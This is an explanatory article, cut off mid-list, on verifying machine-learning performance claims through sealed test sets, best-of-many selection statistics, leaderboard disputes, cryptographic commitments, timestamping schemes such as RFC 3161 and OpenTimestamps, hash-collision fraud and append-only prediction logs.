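# Sealed test sets, timestamped predictions and independent audits as evidence for machine-learning performance claims

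## How can a reported performance figure mislead when nobody has lied?

Companies, laboratories and forecasters usually sum up how well a machine-learning model works in one number. They might report that it reads 90% of scans correctly, solves 79% of a set of programming tasks, or forecasts more accurately than the market. The organisation that publishes the number has usually also built the model, chosen and run the test, and decided what to report, while everyone else sees only the result.

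Three practices help outsiders check performance claims. With a sealed test set, the developer cannot access the test questions until development has ended. With a timestamped prediction, a forecaster records the prediction before the outcome, with a date that the forecaster cannot forge. In a third-party audit, a body that neither built the model nor belongs to the organisation making the claim verifies it. Forecasting platforms, AI evaluators, banks and medical regulators all use some version of these. Fraud is one reason to want them, but a figure can also be very inaccurate when every step behind it was honest.

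### Data splits, metrics and the Brier score

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. On the training set, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers. A model can do well there by memorising, so a good training score means little. On the validation set, developers compare versions of the model and choose one. They then measure the chosen version on the test set, ideally once. The test set is "held out", meaning that nobody used it to build the model. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces this procedure to two rules: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." A benchmark is a test set with a ranking of models attached.

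All of this depends on keeping the test set out of development. A developer who looks at the test score, alters the model and looks again has turned the test set into a second validation set, whatever its label. (Banks use "model validation" for something different, a critical review of whether a model works as intended.)

A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs and the correct answers into a number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it can make a poor model look good. If one patient in ten has a disease, the rule "nobody has it" is 90% accurate. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so the usual metric for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event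 happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 every time. Forecasters report the average over many questions.

### What a hash and a digital signature do

Several of the checks use two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, it is impractical to construct a second file with the same hash. An organisation can therefore publish the hash of a document today and the document itself next year, and anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A hash published for this purpose is called a commitment, because it binds its author to a text without revealing it.

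A digital signature ties a file to a signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature for one particular file, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A signature does not prove that the file's contents are true, and it does not by itself show when the file was signed.

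### Four ways to get a misleading number

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on text from much of the public web, which includes test questions and their solutions. If test items or their answers enter the training data, a problem called contamination, a high score may reflect memory, and the developer may not know. Forecasts can also be affected by temporal leakage, in which information from after a forecast's supposed date reaches the model. A sealed test set prevents contamination because the developer cannot see or query it until development ends, and comparing results on sealed and open tests gives some idea of how much contamination matters.

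Selective reporting is hard to spot because each published figure is accurate. A developer may try twenty versions of a model and publish only the best score, or a forecaster may make two hundred predictions and show clients only the correct ones. Readers can't tell how many attempts were made without a complete log that includes the failures.

Organisations also change tests and predictions after the results are in, often for good reasons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a public list of revisions to a set of AI rankings, records two such changes from autumn 2026. On September 30 Arena rewrote its score for how well an AI agent takes correction, because the old rule gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time. On October 12 it replaced the simple rules it had used to detect an agent's failed computer commands with a language model, and many models shifted. Both changes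 look like improvements, but anyone who edits a rule with the results in view can see whom the edit helps, and a reader who never hears of the edit can't allow for it. A trusted timestamp is evidence from outside the author's control that a file existed by a certain time. If the organisation timestamps the test, the scoring rule or the prediction beforehand, readers can detect later edits. Arena discloses its changes, but it supplies the dates in the log itself.

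Finally, the model that took the test may differ from the one that customers get. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 appeared on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, in a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The ranking's operator later added the downloadable version as a separate entry and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account suggests that the mismatch was more than a misunderstanding. A sealed test would not have exposed it. An outside auditor has to check that the tested and released models are the same, which they can do by comparing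 hashes if they have access to both files.

### The best of many tries, in numbers

Selection deserves a worked example, because the size of the effect surprises people and no single step in it is wrong.

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of all possible questions of some kind. Its score on a test of 500 of them depends partly on which 500 are drawn. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points, so the score will land between 68% and 72% roughly two times in three. Suppose the developer has 27 variants, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on its own fresh set of 500 questions. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The developer can therefore expect the top variant to score about 74%, roughly 4 points too high, and may sincerely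 believe it is the best of the batch.

| Equally good, independent variants | Expected height of the best score, in standard errors | Expected overstatement on 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points |

Going from one variant to ten inflates the reported figure more than going from ten to fifty. Papers on the subject often use √(2 ln N) for the middle column, but this approximation is meant for very large N and is too high at these sizes. For 27 variants, it gives 2.6.

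With a larger test of 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.46 points and the overstatement for 27 variants to about 0.9 points. Large test sets may partly explain why *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial harm from test-set reuse in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one held-out set, and a separate set, used only once, determined the final ranking.

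Real variants gain less than the table suggests, because developers usually run them all on the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all 27 scores rise together. Variants of one base model also tend to fail on the same items. Choosing the top scorer inflates the expected score only through luck that differs between variants. If the scores have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The 4.1-point overstatement falls to 1.3 points at a correlation of 0.9 and to 3.0 points at 0.46.

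Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, fine-tuned several variants of one small open model and compared their answers on two benchmarks. The correlation between variants was 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but only 0.46 on the average that the leaderboard uses to rank models. That average gives each benchmark equal weight, so the smaller benchmark, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, contributed 91% of the chance variation in the average. To adjust a company's score for having been picked as the best of several private variants, an outsider would need to know the number of variants and the correlation between their average scores, and has neither. Under a range of assumptions about that correlation, Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants call for the same statistical threshold as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

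*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this effect directly. It compared systems of identical true quality on shared questions and found that reporting the best result inflated the score by 1.5 points with 3 tries and 4.0 points with 50. The ratio between the two, about 2.7, is the same as in the table. Two equally good systems can therefore have reported scores a couple of points apart because one team made more tries.

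Even if no company tests private variants, a leaderboard can overstate the leader's performance, because picking the top score from many entries favours models that got lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models and two shared the lead with 79.2%. By repeatedly redrawing the tasks and ranking the models again, they estimated that the leading score was 0.9 points too high and that the test could not reliably separate the top 13 models. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Because the bias comes from sampling noise, sealing the test does not remove it, but retesting the winner on fresh questions does.

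### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The figure of 27 variants comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley-Terry, similar to the Elo ratings used in chess, turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and one with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time.

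*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper discloses that several of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. To find models being tested privately, the team collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The answers attributed 27 models to Meta in the period before Llama 4's release, or 43 including the separate ranking for image understanding. Ten were attributed to Google and none to academic laboratories. Such answers are sometimes wrong, so the counts are approximate. Meta then released one model publicly, and it entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the paper's conference abstract.

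Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so they simulated them and estimated the gain from testing 20 variants at about 50 points. They also ran a small experiment on the live site, in which two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between.

The operator, then named LMArena, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the gap between the identical copies was within the published margins of error. It denied any favouritism, saying that every provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January. LMArena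 made its strongest objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, which responded to an earlier simulation that had shown a gain of about 100 points. It argued that choosing a variant that is truly better differs from choosing one that got lucky, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

The two estimates measure different things and are closer than they look. If the variants are identical, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of 6.3 points, and the best of 50 should score about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's 11. Singh and colleagues get larger gains because they assume that variants differ in real skill. In one of their illustrations, skill has a standard deviation of 20 points and the best of 50 gains about 56. If skill and noise are normally distributed, the gain divides in proportion to their variances, here 400 and 40, so roughly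 nine-tenths of it would be real. LMArena is therefore closer to right about statistical error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) does give a higher estimate for noise alone, 32 to 56 points for the best of 27 depending on the set-up, but from only 4,676 contests.

The complaint about fairness still holds. A provider who enters one model has only one chance at a high score, and Singh and colleagues show in simulation that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's provider may choose among several. "Real skill" here also means skill at winning Arena votes, which providers can train for. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on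 a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena made the fair but limited objection that ArenaHard uses an AI judge in place of human voters and is not representative of the live site.

Singh and colleagues mainly wanted to stop providers from withdrawing scores. They asked for every variant's result to be published and for a cap on how many variants a provider may test. LMArena promised only to mark a model's score "provisional" if the model came out of more than ten parallel private tests, until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood in late October 2026, are broader. Any model tested anonymously before release now carries a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in to correct for luck in the earlier score. A provider who wants a score listed at an early release must also confirm in writing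 that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Providers may still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Arena sends those results only to the provider, and the rules don't require the losing scores, or the number of them, to be published.

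## How does a timestamp prove that a prediction came before the outcome?

Long before computers existed, scientists were claiming discoveries without disclosing them. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), the law of springs that now bears his name. Few readers could have worked out the law from the anagram, but afterwards anyone could check that the letters matched. Galileo had earlier used an anagram for the phases of Venus. Anagrams are weak evidence, though, because the same letters can spell different claims, and a dishonest author could choose between them later. When Galileo hid a discovery about Saturn in 37 letters, Johannes Kepler rearranged all 37 into a line of rough Latin about two moons of Mars.

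### Commitments and nonces

A commitment is the modern version of the anagram. It must be *hiding*, meaning that nobody can work out the text from the published string, and *binding*, meaning that the author can't later produce a different text that fits the same string. Galileo's anagram was not binding, because Kepler found a different solution to it. A sound hash function is binding, but it hides the text only if the text is hard to guess, and most forecasts are easy to guess.

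Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but if a forecast has only a few possible values, a reader can uncover it by hashing each one and seeing which matches the published hash. A yes-or-no forecast requires hashing only "yes" and "no". If the forecast is a two-decimal probability such as "0.73", the reader hashes all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

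The remedy is a nonce, a long random number that the forecaster writes into the file next to the forecast and keeps secret until the reveal. If the nonce has 128 random bits, a reader who wants to test the guess "0.73" would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ nonces, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. To open the commitment, the forecaster publishes the forecast and the nonce together, so a forecaster who loses the nonce can no longer prove what the forecast was.

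The file's layout should also allow only one reading. If a percentage directly follows the nonce, a file ending in "a712" could contain a nonce ending in "a7" and a forecast of 12%, or a nonce ending in "a71" and a forecast of 2%. The author could then choose the better reading after the event. Fixing the nonce's length or labelling the fields removes the ambiguity.

### Why the forecaster's own clock proves nothing

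A commitment fixes the text of a prediction but not its date. Software normally dates a record by reading the computer's clock, and whoever runs the computer can set the clock or edit the date. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) explains that the hard part is proving that nobody forged the date afterwards. A company can also forge the dates in its own database, even if it signs them. A forecaster could enter yesterday's result today, date the entry last month, and have a log that looks the same as one from someone who predicted the result. The date therefore has to come from a party, or a crowd, that the forecaster doesn't control.

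One way to prove when a document was written is to deposit it with someone else. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) calls this a "digital safety-deposit box" and lists its faults. The keeper can read the document, has to store it indefinitely, may lose it, and may collude with the client to lie about the date. If the client sends only a hash, the keeper can't read the document, and if the keeper returns a signed receipt with the hash and the time, it doesn't need to store anything. Collusion is harder to prevent. RFC 3161, the usual standard for timestamps, requires users to trust the keeper not to collude, while linked timestamps and OpenTimestamps try to prevent collusion.

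### A signed receipt: RFC 3161

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, specified a standard form for such receipts. A time-stamping authority issues the receipts, which are called tokens. The process has four steps.

1. The forecaster hashes the file and sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and, optionally, a random number. The standard calls this number a nonce as well, but it only shows that the authority's reply is fresh and not a replay of an old one. It does not hide the forecast, so the file still needs a nonce of its own.
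2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never sees the file. It puts the hash, the time and a unique serial number into a token, and signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
3. The forecaster checks the signature, the hash and the random number, and stores the token with the file.
4. After the event, the forecaster hands over both. A reader hashes the file, compares the result with the hash in the token, and verifies the signature with the authority's public key. The reader also checks that the authority's certificate, in which another organisation vouches for that key, was valid and that nobody has revoked it.

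A token can include the accuracy of its time. If the time is 12:00:00 and the accuracy is one second, the authority created the token no later than 12:00:01, so a cautious reader compares 12:00:01 with the time of the event. The authority leaves the requester's name out of the token, so unless forecasters put their names in the file, the token shows only that somebody had the forecast.

This system works only if the authority is honest and keeps its key secret. A dishonest authority can sign any date it likes. A thief who copies the key can make backdated tokens that look valid, and Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. They suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of every token it issues, or that the user get tokens from two authorities. If the authority closes in an orderly way, it revokes its certificate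 and records a harmless reason, such as "cessation of operation", and its old tokens remain valid. If it records no reason, then under the standard, readers must reject all of them. This matters for long-range forecasts, because a company that timestamps a forecast about 2040 may close before then.

### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta wanted dates that would hold up even if the service was crooked. Their solution was to make each certificate depend on the one before it. The service's nth certificate is

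Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here tₙ is the time, IDₙ identifies the client and yₙ is the hash of the client's document. The linking information Lₙ repeats these details for the previous request and adds H(Lₙ₋₁), a hash of the previous linking information, which depends on all earlier requests. The service signs the certificate and, once the next request arrives, tells the client who made that request. Anyone who doubts certificate 500 can ask client 501 for the next certificate, which must contain the hash from certificate 500, then ask client 502, and so on.

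To backdate a forecast, the service would have to include the forecast's hash in the certificates it issued just after the false time, but other clients already hold those certificates. It can't postdate a forecast either, because the certificate would have to contain hashes from requests that haven't arrived yet. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged one remaining way for the service to cheat, which is to invent a chain of fake clients longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

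Publishing the chain's latest hash makes this fraud much harder, because a fake chain would have to lead to the published hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing it in newspaper advertisements, since libraries in many places keep old newspapers on microfilm. Surety has done this since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), which shows Haber in 2018 with the current hash in the *New York Times*. A forger would have to alter the copies in all those libraries to insert a forecast before a hash that had already been printed.

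Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The document's hash seeds a random-number generator that picks k other users, who must each sign and date the hash. If half of all users are willing to cheat, a forger needs about 2ᵏ attempts to find a hash that picks only cheaters, or about 10¹⁸ attempts when k is 60. The practical drawback is that dozens of strangers have to answer promptly.

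### Merkle trees

A long chain is slow to check. If the service publishes a hash after every million requests, a reader may have to follow up to a million links. Bayer and colleagues reduced the number of steps by using a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that Ralph Merkle had devised earlier for another purpose.

For example, an operator might have eight forecasts, each in its own file, with hashes h1 to h8. The operator combines the hashes in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, then pairs and hashes the results until one hash is left. The operator only has to publish this last hash, called the root.

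```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To prove that forecast 3 was in the tree, its author supplies the file and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. A reader hashes the file to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, puts h12 in front to get h1234, and adds h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, forecast 3 existed before the operator published that root. The proof has to record whether each supplied hash goes on the left or right, because the order affects the result.

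A tree of N forecasts needs log₂ N hashes per proof, rounded up, so doubling the number of forecasts adds only one hash to each proof. With a million forecasts, each proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 256 bits each.

The proof for forecast 3 reveals h4, the hash of someone else's forecast, so each file needs its own nonce. If all eight files shared one, opening forecast 3 would disclose it, and readers could work out forecast 4 by hashing each possible answer with that nonce until one matched h4. The proof doesn't show how the other seven forecasts turned out, so a forecaster could commit to many predictions and open only the one that came true.

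### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps, a free open-source system that Peter Todd announced in 2016, uses the Bitcoin blockchain in place of the newspaper. The blockchain is a public ledger made up of blocks of transactions, and thousands of computers store copies of it. Each block's header contains the hash of the previous block's header, much like the links in Haber and Stornetta's chain.

The user's software hashes the file, appends a random number, hashes the result and sends this second hash to several "calendar" servers. Each server combines the hashes from many users into a Merkle tree and puts the root into a single Bitcoin transaction, so one small fee covers all of them. Bitcoin also builds a Merkle tree from the transactions in each block and stores its root in the block header. The finished proof is a list of the hashing steps that lead from the file through both trees to one block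 header.

At first the user has only an incomplete proof that relies on a calendar server. Some hours later, the user runs an "upgrade" command to fetch the rest. A reader can then check the timestamp with only the file, the proof and a copy of Bitcoin's block headers, even if the calendar servers have disappeared. A forger who wanted to insert a forecast into an old block would have to redo the computation behind that block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network.

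The random number that the software adds keeps the forecast secret from the calendar servers, but the proof file also contains the plain hash of the original file. Anyone who sees the proof for a one-word forecast can therefore find the word by hashing likely candidates, unless the original file itself includes a random number.

Bitcoin timestamps are approximate. A new block appears about every ten minutes, and the "miner" who creates it chooses its timestamp within limits. Other computers accept a timestamp up to two hours in the future. They also accept one earlier than the previous block's, as long as it is later than the median timestamp of the last eleven blocks, which is usually about an hour in the past. A timestamp that is too early is the dangerous error for forecasts, because it could make a forecast appear to come before an event that it followed. Bitcoin timestamps are therefore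 precise enough for an election forecast made several hours ahead, but not for a bet on the next ten minutes of trading.

### How the schemes compare

| | RFC 3161 authority | Linked chain with printed hashes | OpenTimestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader must trust | The authority's honesty, clock and key | The hash function and the surviving copies of the newspaper | The hash function, and that nobody can outpace Bitcoin's network |
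| Time precision | As stated in the token, often a second or better | The gap between neighbouring requests, or the publication date if only the newspaper survives | A few hours |
| If the provider closes | Tokens stay valid after an orderly closure | Proofs work if the owner kept the path to a printed hash | Finished proofs work, unfinished ones may be lost |
| Standing in EU courts | Presumed accurate if "qualified" | Admissible, but the owner may have to prove that it works | Admissible, but the owner may have to prove that it works |

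The last row reflects the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014. A timestamp is "qualified" if it comes from a provider that a national regulator has approved and supervises, and meets technical requirements that include a time source linked to UTC. Courts must presume that the date on a qualified timestamp is correct and that the data hasn't changed, so anyone who disputes either has to produce evidence. A court can't reject other electronic timestamps merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but a party relying on one may have to explain the technology behind it, such as Merkle trees, to the judge.

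Starling Lab generally recommends RFC 3161 timestamps from a reputable provider, unless a project needs to avoid trusting anyone, and adds that users can get a blockchain timestamp as well. Using both makes sense for forecasts that someone may later dispute. The RFC 3161 authority supplies a precise time, the blockchain makes it hard for the authority to lie by more than a few hours, and the proofs take up a few kilobytes.

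Timestamps become less reliable over time, because authorities retire keys and researchers find weaknesses in hash functions. The owner can renew a timestamp before the old method fails by using a newer method to stamp the document and its old certificate together. If the owner stamps only the certificate and someone later learns to make two files with the same hash under the old function, the certificate could fit a second document, and the new stamp wouldn't show which of the two had existed at the time of the original stamp. Haber and Stornetta thought in 1991 that stamping the certificate was enough, but they corrected this in their 1992 paper with Bayer.

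### Proving that a file is not older than it looks

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may be much older. Haber and Stornetta therefore described a timestamp as evidence only that nobody had backdated the document. For most forecasts, an earlier origin is not a problem, since an election is harder to predict in January than in May. The file's age does matter if a company sells its forecasts as recent, or says that a model released in April produced them.

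To show that a file is recent, its author can include public information that nobody could have predicted. Starling Lab gives the example of kidnappers who photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. A forecaster could include the closing prices of a hundred shares or the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. If the file contains a block hash from 17:00 and has a timestamp from 18:00, the author completed it within that hour. A single headline such as "Shares fall" isn't enough, because an author could prepare one version for a rise and another for a fall.

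Even then, the evidence shows only when the file was made. A forecaster can paste today's block hash next to a probability chosen in January. To show that the probability is also new, the forecaster would have to make it depend on the new data, for instance by letting a reader rerun the model on that day's inputs.

The date when the outcome was first known can also be uncertain. A statistics office may know the unemployment rate days before announcing it, so a timestamp from the evening before the announcement doesn't rule out a leak. A live forecast's timestamp has to come before anyone knew the answer.

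### What happens when the hash function is weak

Each of these schemes dates a hash. If an author can make two files with the same hash (a collision), a correct timestamp will fit both, and the author can choose between them after the outcome is known. A collision is much easier to find than a file that matches a given hash, because any matching pair will do. With an n-bit hash, trial and error takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts to find a collision, compared with 2ⁿ to match a given hash. An author who is free to choose the nonce can vary it to produce many files for this search.

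*Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) describes a more ambitious fraud. In its example, "Nostradamus" places an advertisement in the *New York Times* in early 2006 with a hash of what he says are his predictions, including the year-end prices of all the S&P 500 stocks. He uses MD5, then a common hash function with 128-bit output. In early 2007 he reveals a message that starts with the correct prices, continues with rambling predictions about later events, and has the published hash. He could not have prepared a message in advance for every possible combination of prices.

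The Nostradamus attack exploits the way MD5 and many other hash functions process a file block by block, carrying an internal value from each block to the next. If two messages of equal length reach the same internal value and then continue identically, they have the same hash.

1. Before the advertisement, he takes 2ᵏ different internal values and searches for blocks that make them collide in pairs. He repeats this with the survivors until all of them lead to one final hash, H. Kelsey and Kohno call the result a diamond structure.
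2. He publishes H.
3. When the prices are known, he writes them down and tries different filler blocks after them until the internal value matches one in his structure. This takes about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ attempts.
4. He appends the stored blocks that lead from that value to H.

Kelsey and Kohno estimate that the attack takes about 2⁸⁷ steps for MD5, 2¹⁰⁸ for its successor SHA-1 and 2¹⁷² for SHA-256. At a hypothetical 10²¹ steps per second, MD5 would take about 43 hours, SHA-1 about 10,000 years and SHA-256 about 2 × 10²³ years. These figures assume plain trial and error, and a flaw in the hash function can reduce the number of steps.

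The fraud is far easier when the possible outcomes fit on a short list. On 30 November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the next president, and they published the MD5 hash of their prediction. Further down the page, they admitted that they had twelve predictions with that same hash, including PDFs naming Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey.

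To make the files match, Stevens and colleagues hid an image in each PDF and filled it with blocks from a diamond structure. The twelve files required eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary quad-core computer, so this equipment could have produced the whole set in about three weeks. Each file contained only one candidate's name, and even a bit-by-bit inspection of one file could not have shown that eleven others had the same hash. The team also showed that one digital signature was valid for all twelve. A time-stamping authority that accepted the MD5 hash would have issued an accurate token, and whichever file the team revealed after the election would have passed every check.

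RFC 3161 advises authorities to refuse hash functions they know to be weak, although in 2001 its examples of hash lengths were MD5 and SHA-1. An authority can check only the hash it receives, so if a forecaster writes an MD5 hash of the forecast into a file and timestamps the file with SHA-256, the forecast is still only as secure as MD5. Readers can also insist on a short plain-text format, which leaves little room for filler. Haber and Stornetta estimated that only about one in 128ᴺ strings of N bytes is acceptable English.

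The sound choices for new commitments are the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, and SHA-3. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, recommends both as replacements for SHA-1 and wants federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 as soon as possible, and by the end of 2030 at the latest. In 2015, it had already told them to stop using SHA-1 to create timestamps. NIST's draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) also proposed retiring the 224-bit versions of both newer families, so 256 bits is a sensible minimum.

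Digital signatures are now a bigger worry than these hash functions. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected methods, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected, and urged a faster move to them. That move replaces existing digital signatures (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*), but it doesn't require abandoning SHA-256. If someone breaks the signature method behind an RFC 3161 token, they can forge tokens with any past date. Owners of old tokens can protect them by timestamping each file and its token together now, either through OpenTimestamps or with an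 authority that already uses post-quantum signatures.

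## What must a prediction log contain so that failures cannot be dropped?

A timestamp proves that a forecast existed before the outcome, but not how many other forecasts the forecaster made. Suppose a forecaster wants a perfect record on ten yes-or-no events. These can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the forecaster writes 1,024 logs, one for each, adds a different nonce to each and timestamps them all. After the tenth event, the forecaster reveals the one log that got everything right and deletes the rest. Readers who think it was the only log will be impressed, because someone tossing a coin would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well. OpenTimestamps is free, so the fraud takes only a little computer time.

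A forecaster who accepts one wrong prediction in ten needs only 128 logs. Sixteen well-chosen logs guarantee that one of them gets at least six of the first seven events right, and combining each with all eight possible results for the other three events guarantees that one log gets at least nine out of ten right. If the forecaster timestamps each forecast as a separate file, a perfect record takes only 20 files, with a "yes" and a "no" for each event. These methods always work, whereas picking the best of many honest attempts still takes some luck.

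### Rules to set before the first forecast

To prevent this, a missing forecast has to be as visible as a wrong one. Before starting, the forecaster publishes a list of questions, or a rule that generates them, such as "every monthly US jobs report in 2027". The forecaster also numbers the entries, so that a reader who finds 46 and 48 will ask for 47. (Investment performance standards address a similar trick, in which a fund manager shows clients only the accounts that did well.)

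Numbering the entries doesn't help if the forecaster secretly keeps 1,024 logs, each numbered from 1 to 10. All the entries therefore need to come from one public identity, such as a named company with a signing key it announced in advance. Cryptography can't stop a company from running five logs under five names and later claiming the best one. A log deserves little credit if its owner claimed it only after the results were in.

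The forecaster also needs to set a date for opening every entry. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes a live log that follows some of these rules for an underwater volcano off Oregon. Roughly once a month, the team publishes the hashes of its secret forecasts in a document that also lists every earlier hash. A public archive dates each version and keeps the old ones, so the team can't remove a hash unnoticed. The twelfth release uses data up to 28 October 2026.

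Lei and colleagues promise to publish every forecast, right or wrong, after the next eruption. If the forecasts prove wrong, the team will publish them "at a later date", which it doesn't specify. The team plans to develop the statistical criteria for a successful forecast after opening the files, so although it can't hide that a forecast existed, it can choose what counts as success once it knows the outcome. It could fix both problems by setting a final opening date and a scoring rule before the volcano erupts.

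The scoring rule has to cover missing forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten events and seven happen. The average Brier score is 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 every time. If the forecaster never reveals the three wrong forecasts and readers average the other seven, the score is an excellent 0.01. Treating each missing forecast as 0.5 gives an average of 0.082, which is still much too low, because each wrong forecast then scores 0.25 instead of 0.81.

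The score for a missing forecast should depend on when it went missing. If there was no entry by the deadline, the forecaster skipped the question without knowing the answer, and a neutral score of 0.25 is reasonable. If the forecaster made a commitment and never opened it, they may have known the answer when they decided not to, so the forecast should get the worst possible score, 1. In the example, this raises the average to 0.307, and hiding the failures no longer helps the forecaster. The rule is harsh on someone who honestly lost a nonce, but outsiders can't distinguish that from hiding a failure.

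### How an append-only log exposes deletions

A forecaster who keeps the log on their own website could delete entry 47 and renumber the rest. An append-only log lets readers detect this. Certificate Transparency, a widely used system of this kind, records the certificates that organisations called certificate authorities issue to confirm websites' identities. Without it, a certificate authority could issue a false certificate for a bank's website without the bank finding out.

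transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes the process. The authority sends each certificate to several logs, and each log's server returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. The server adds new certificates to a Merkle tree, the tree of hashes described earlier, and signs the new root. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert website owners to certificates they didn't expect. Chrome and Safari require at least two signed promises, so a certificate that nobody has logged is of little use. Forecasts have no equivalent of the browser, so clients and competition organisers would have to refuse to count unlogged ones.

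Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define two kinds of proof in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree, as in the earlier example with eight forecasts. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. Their example is a log that grows from three entries to seven.

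```
 After 3 entries               After 7 entries

    old root                       new root
    /      \                     /          \
  h12       h3               h1234           h567
  /  \                       /    \          /   \
 h1   h2                  h12      h34     h56    h7
                          / \      / \     / \
                         h1  h2   h3  h4  h5  h6
```

Suppose a reader saved the old root. To prove consistency, the operator supplies h12, h3, h4 and h567.

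1. The reader combines h12 and h3, which must give the old root.
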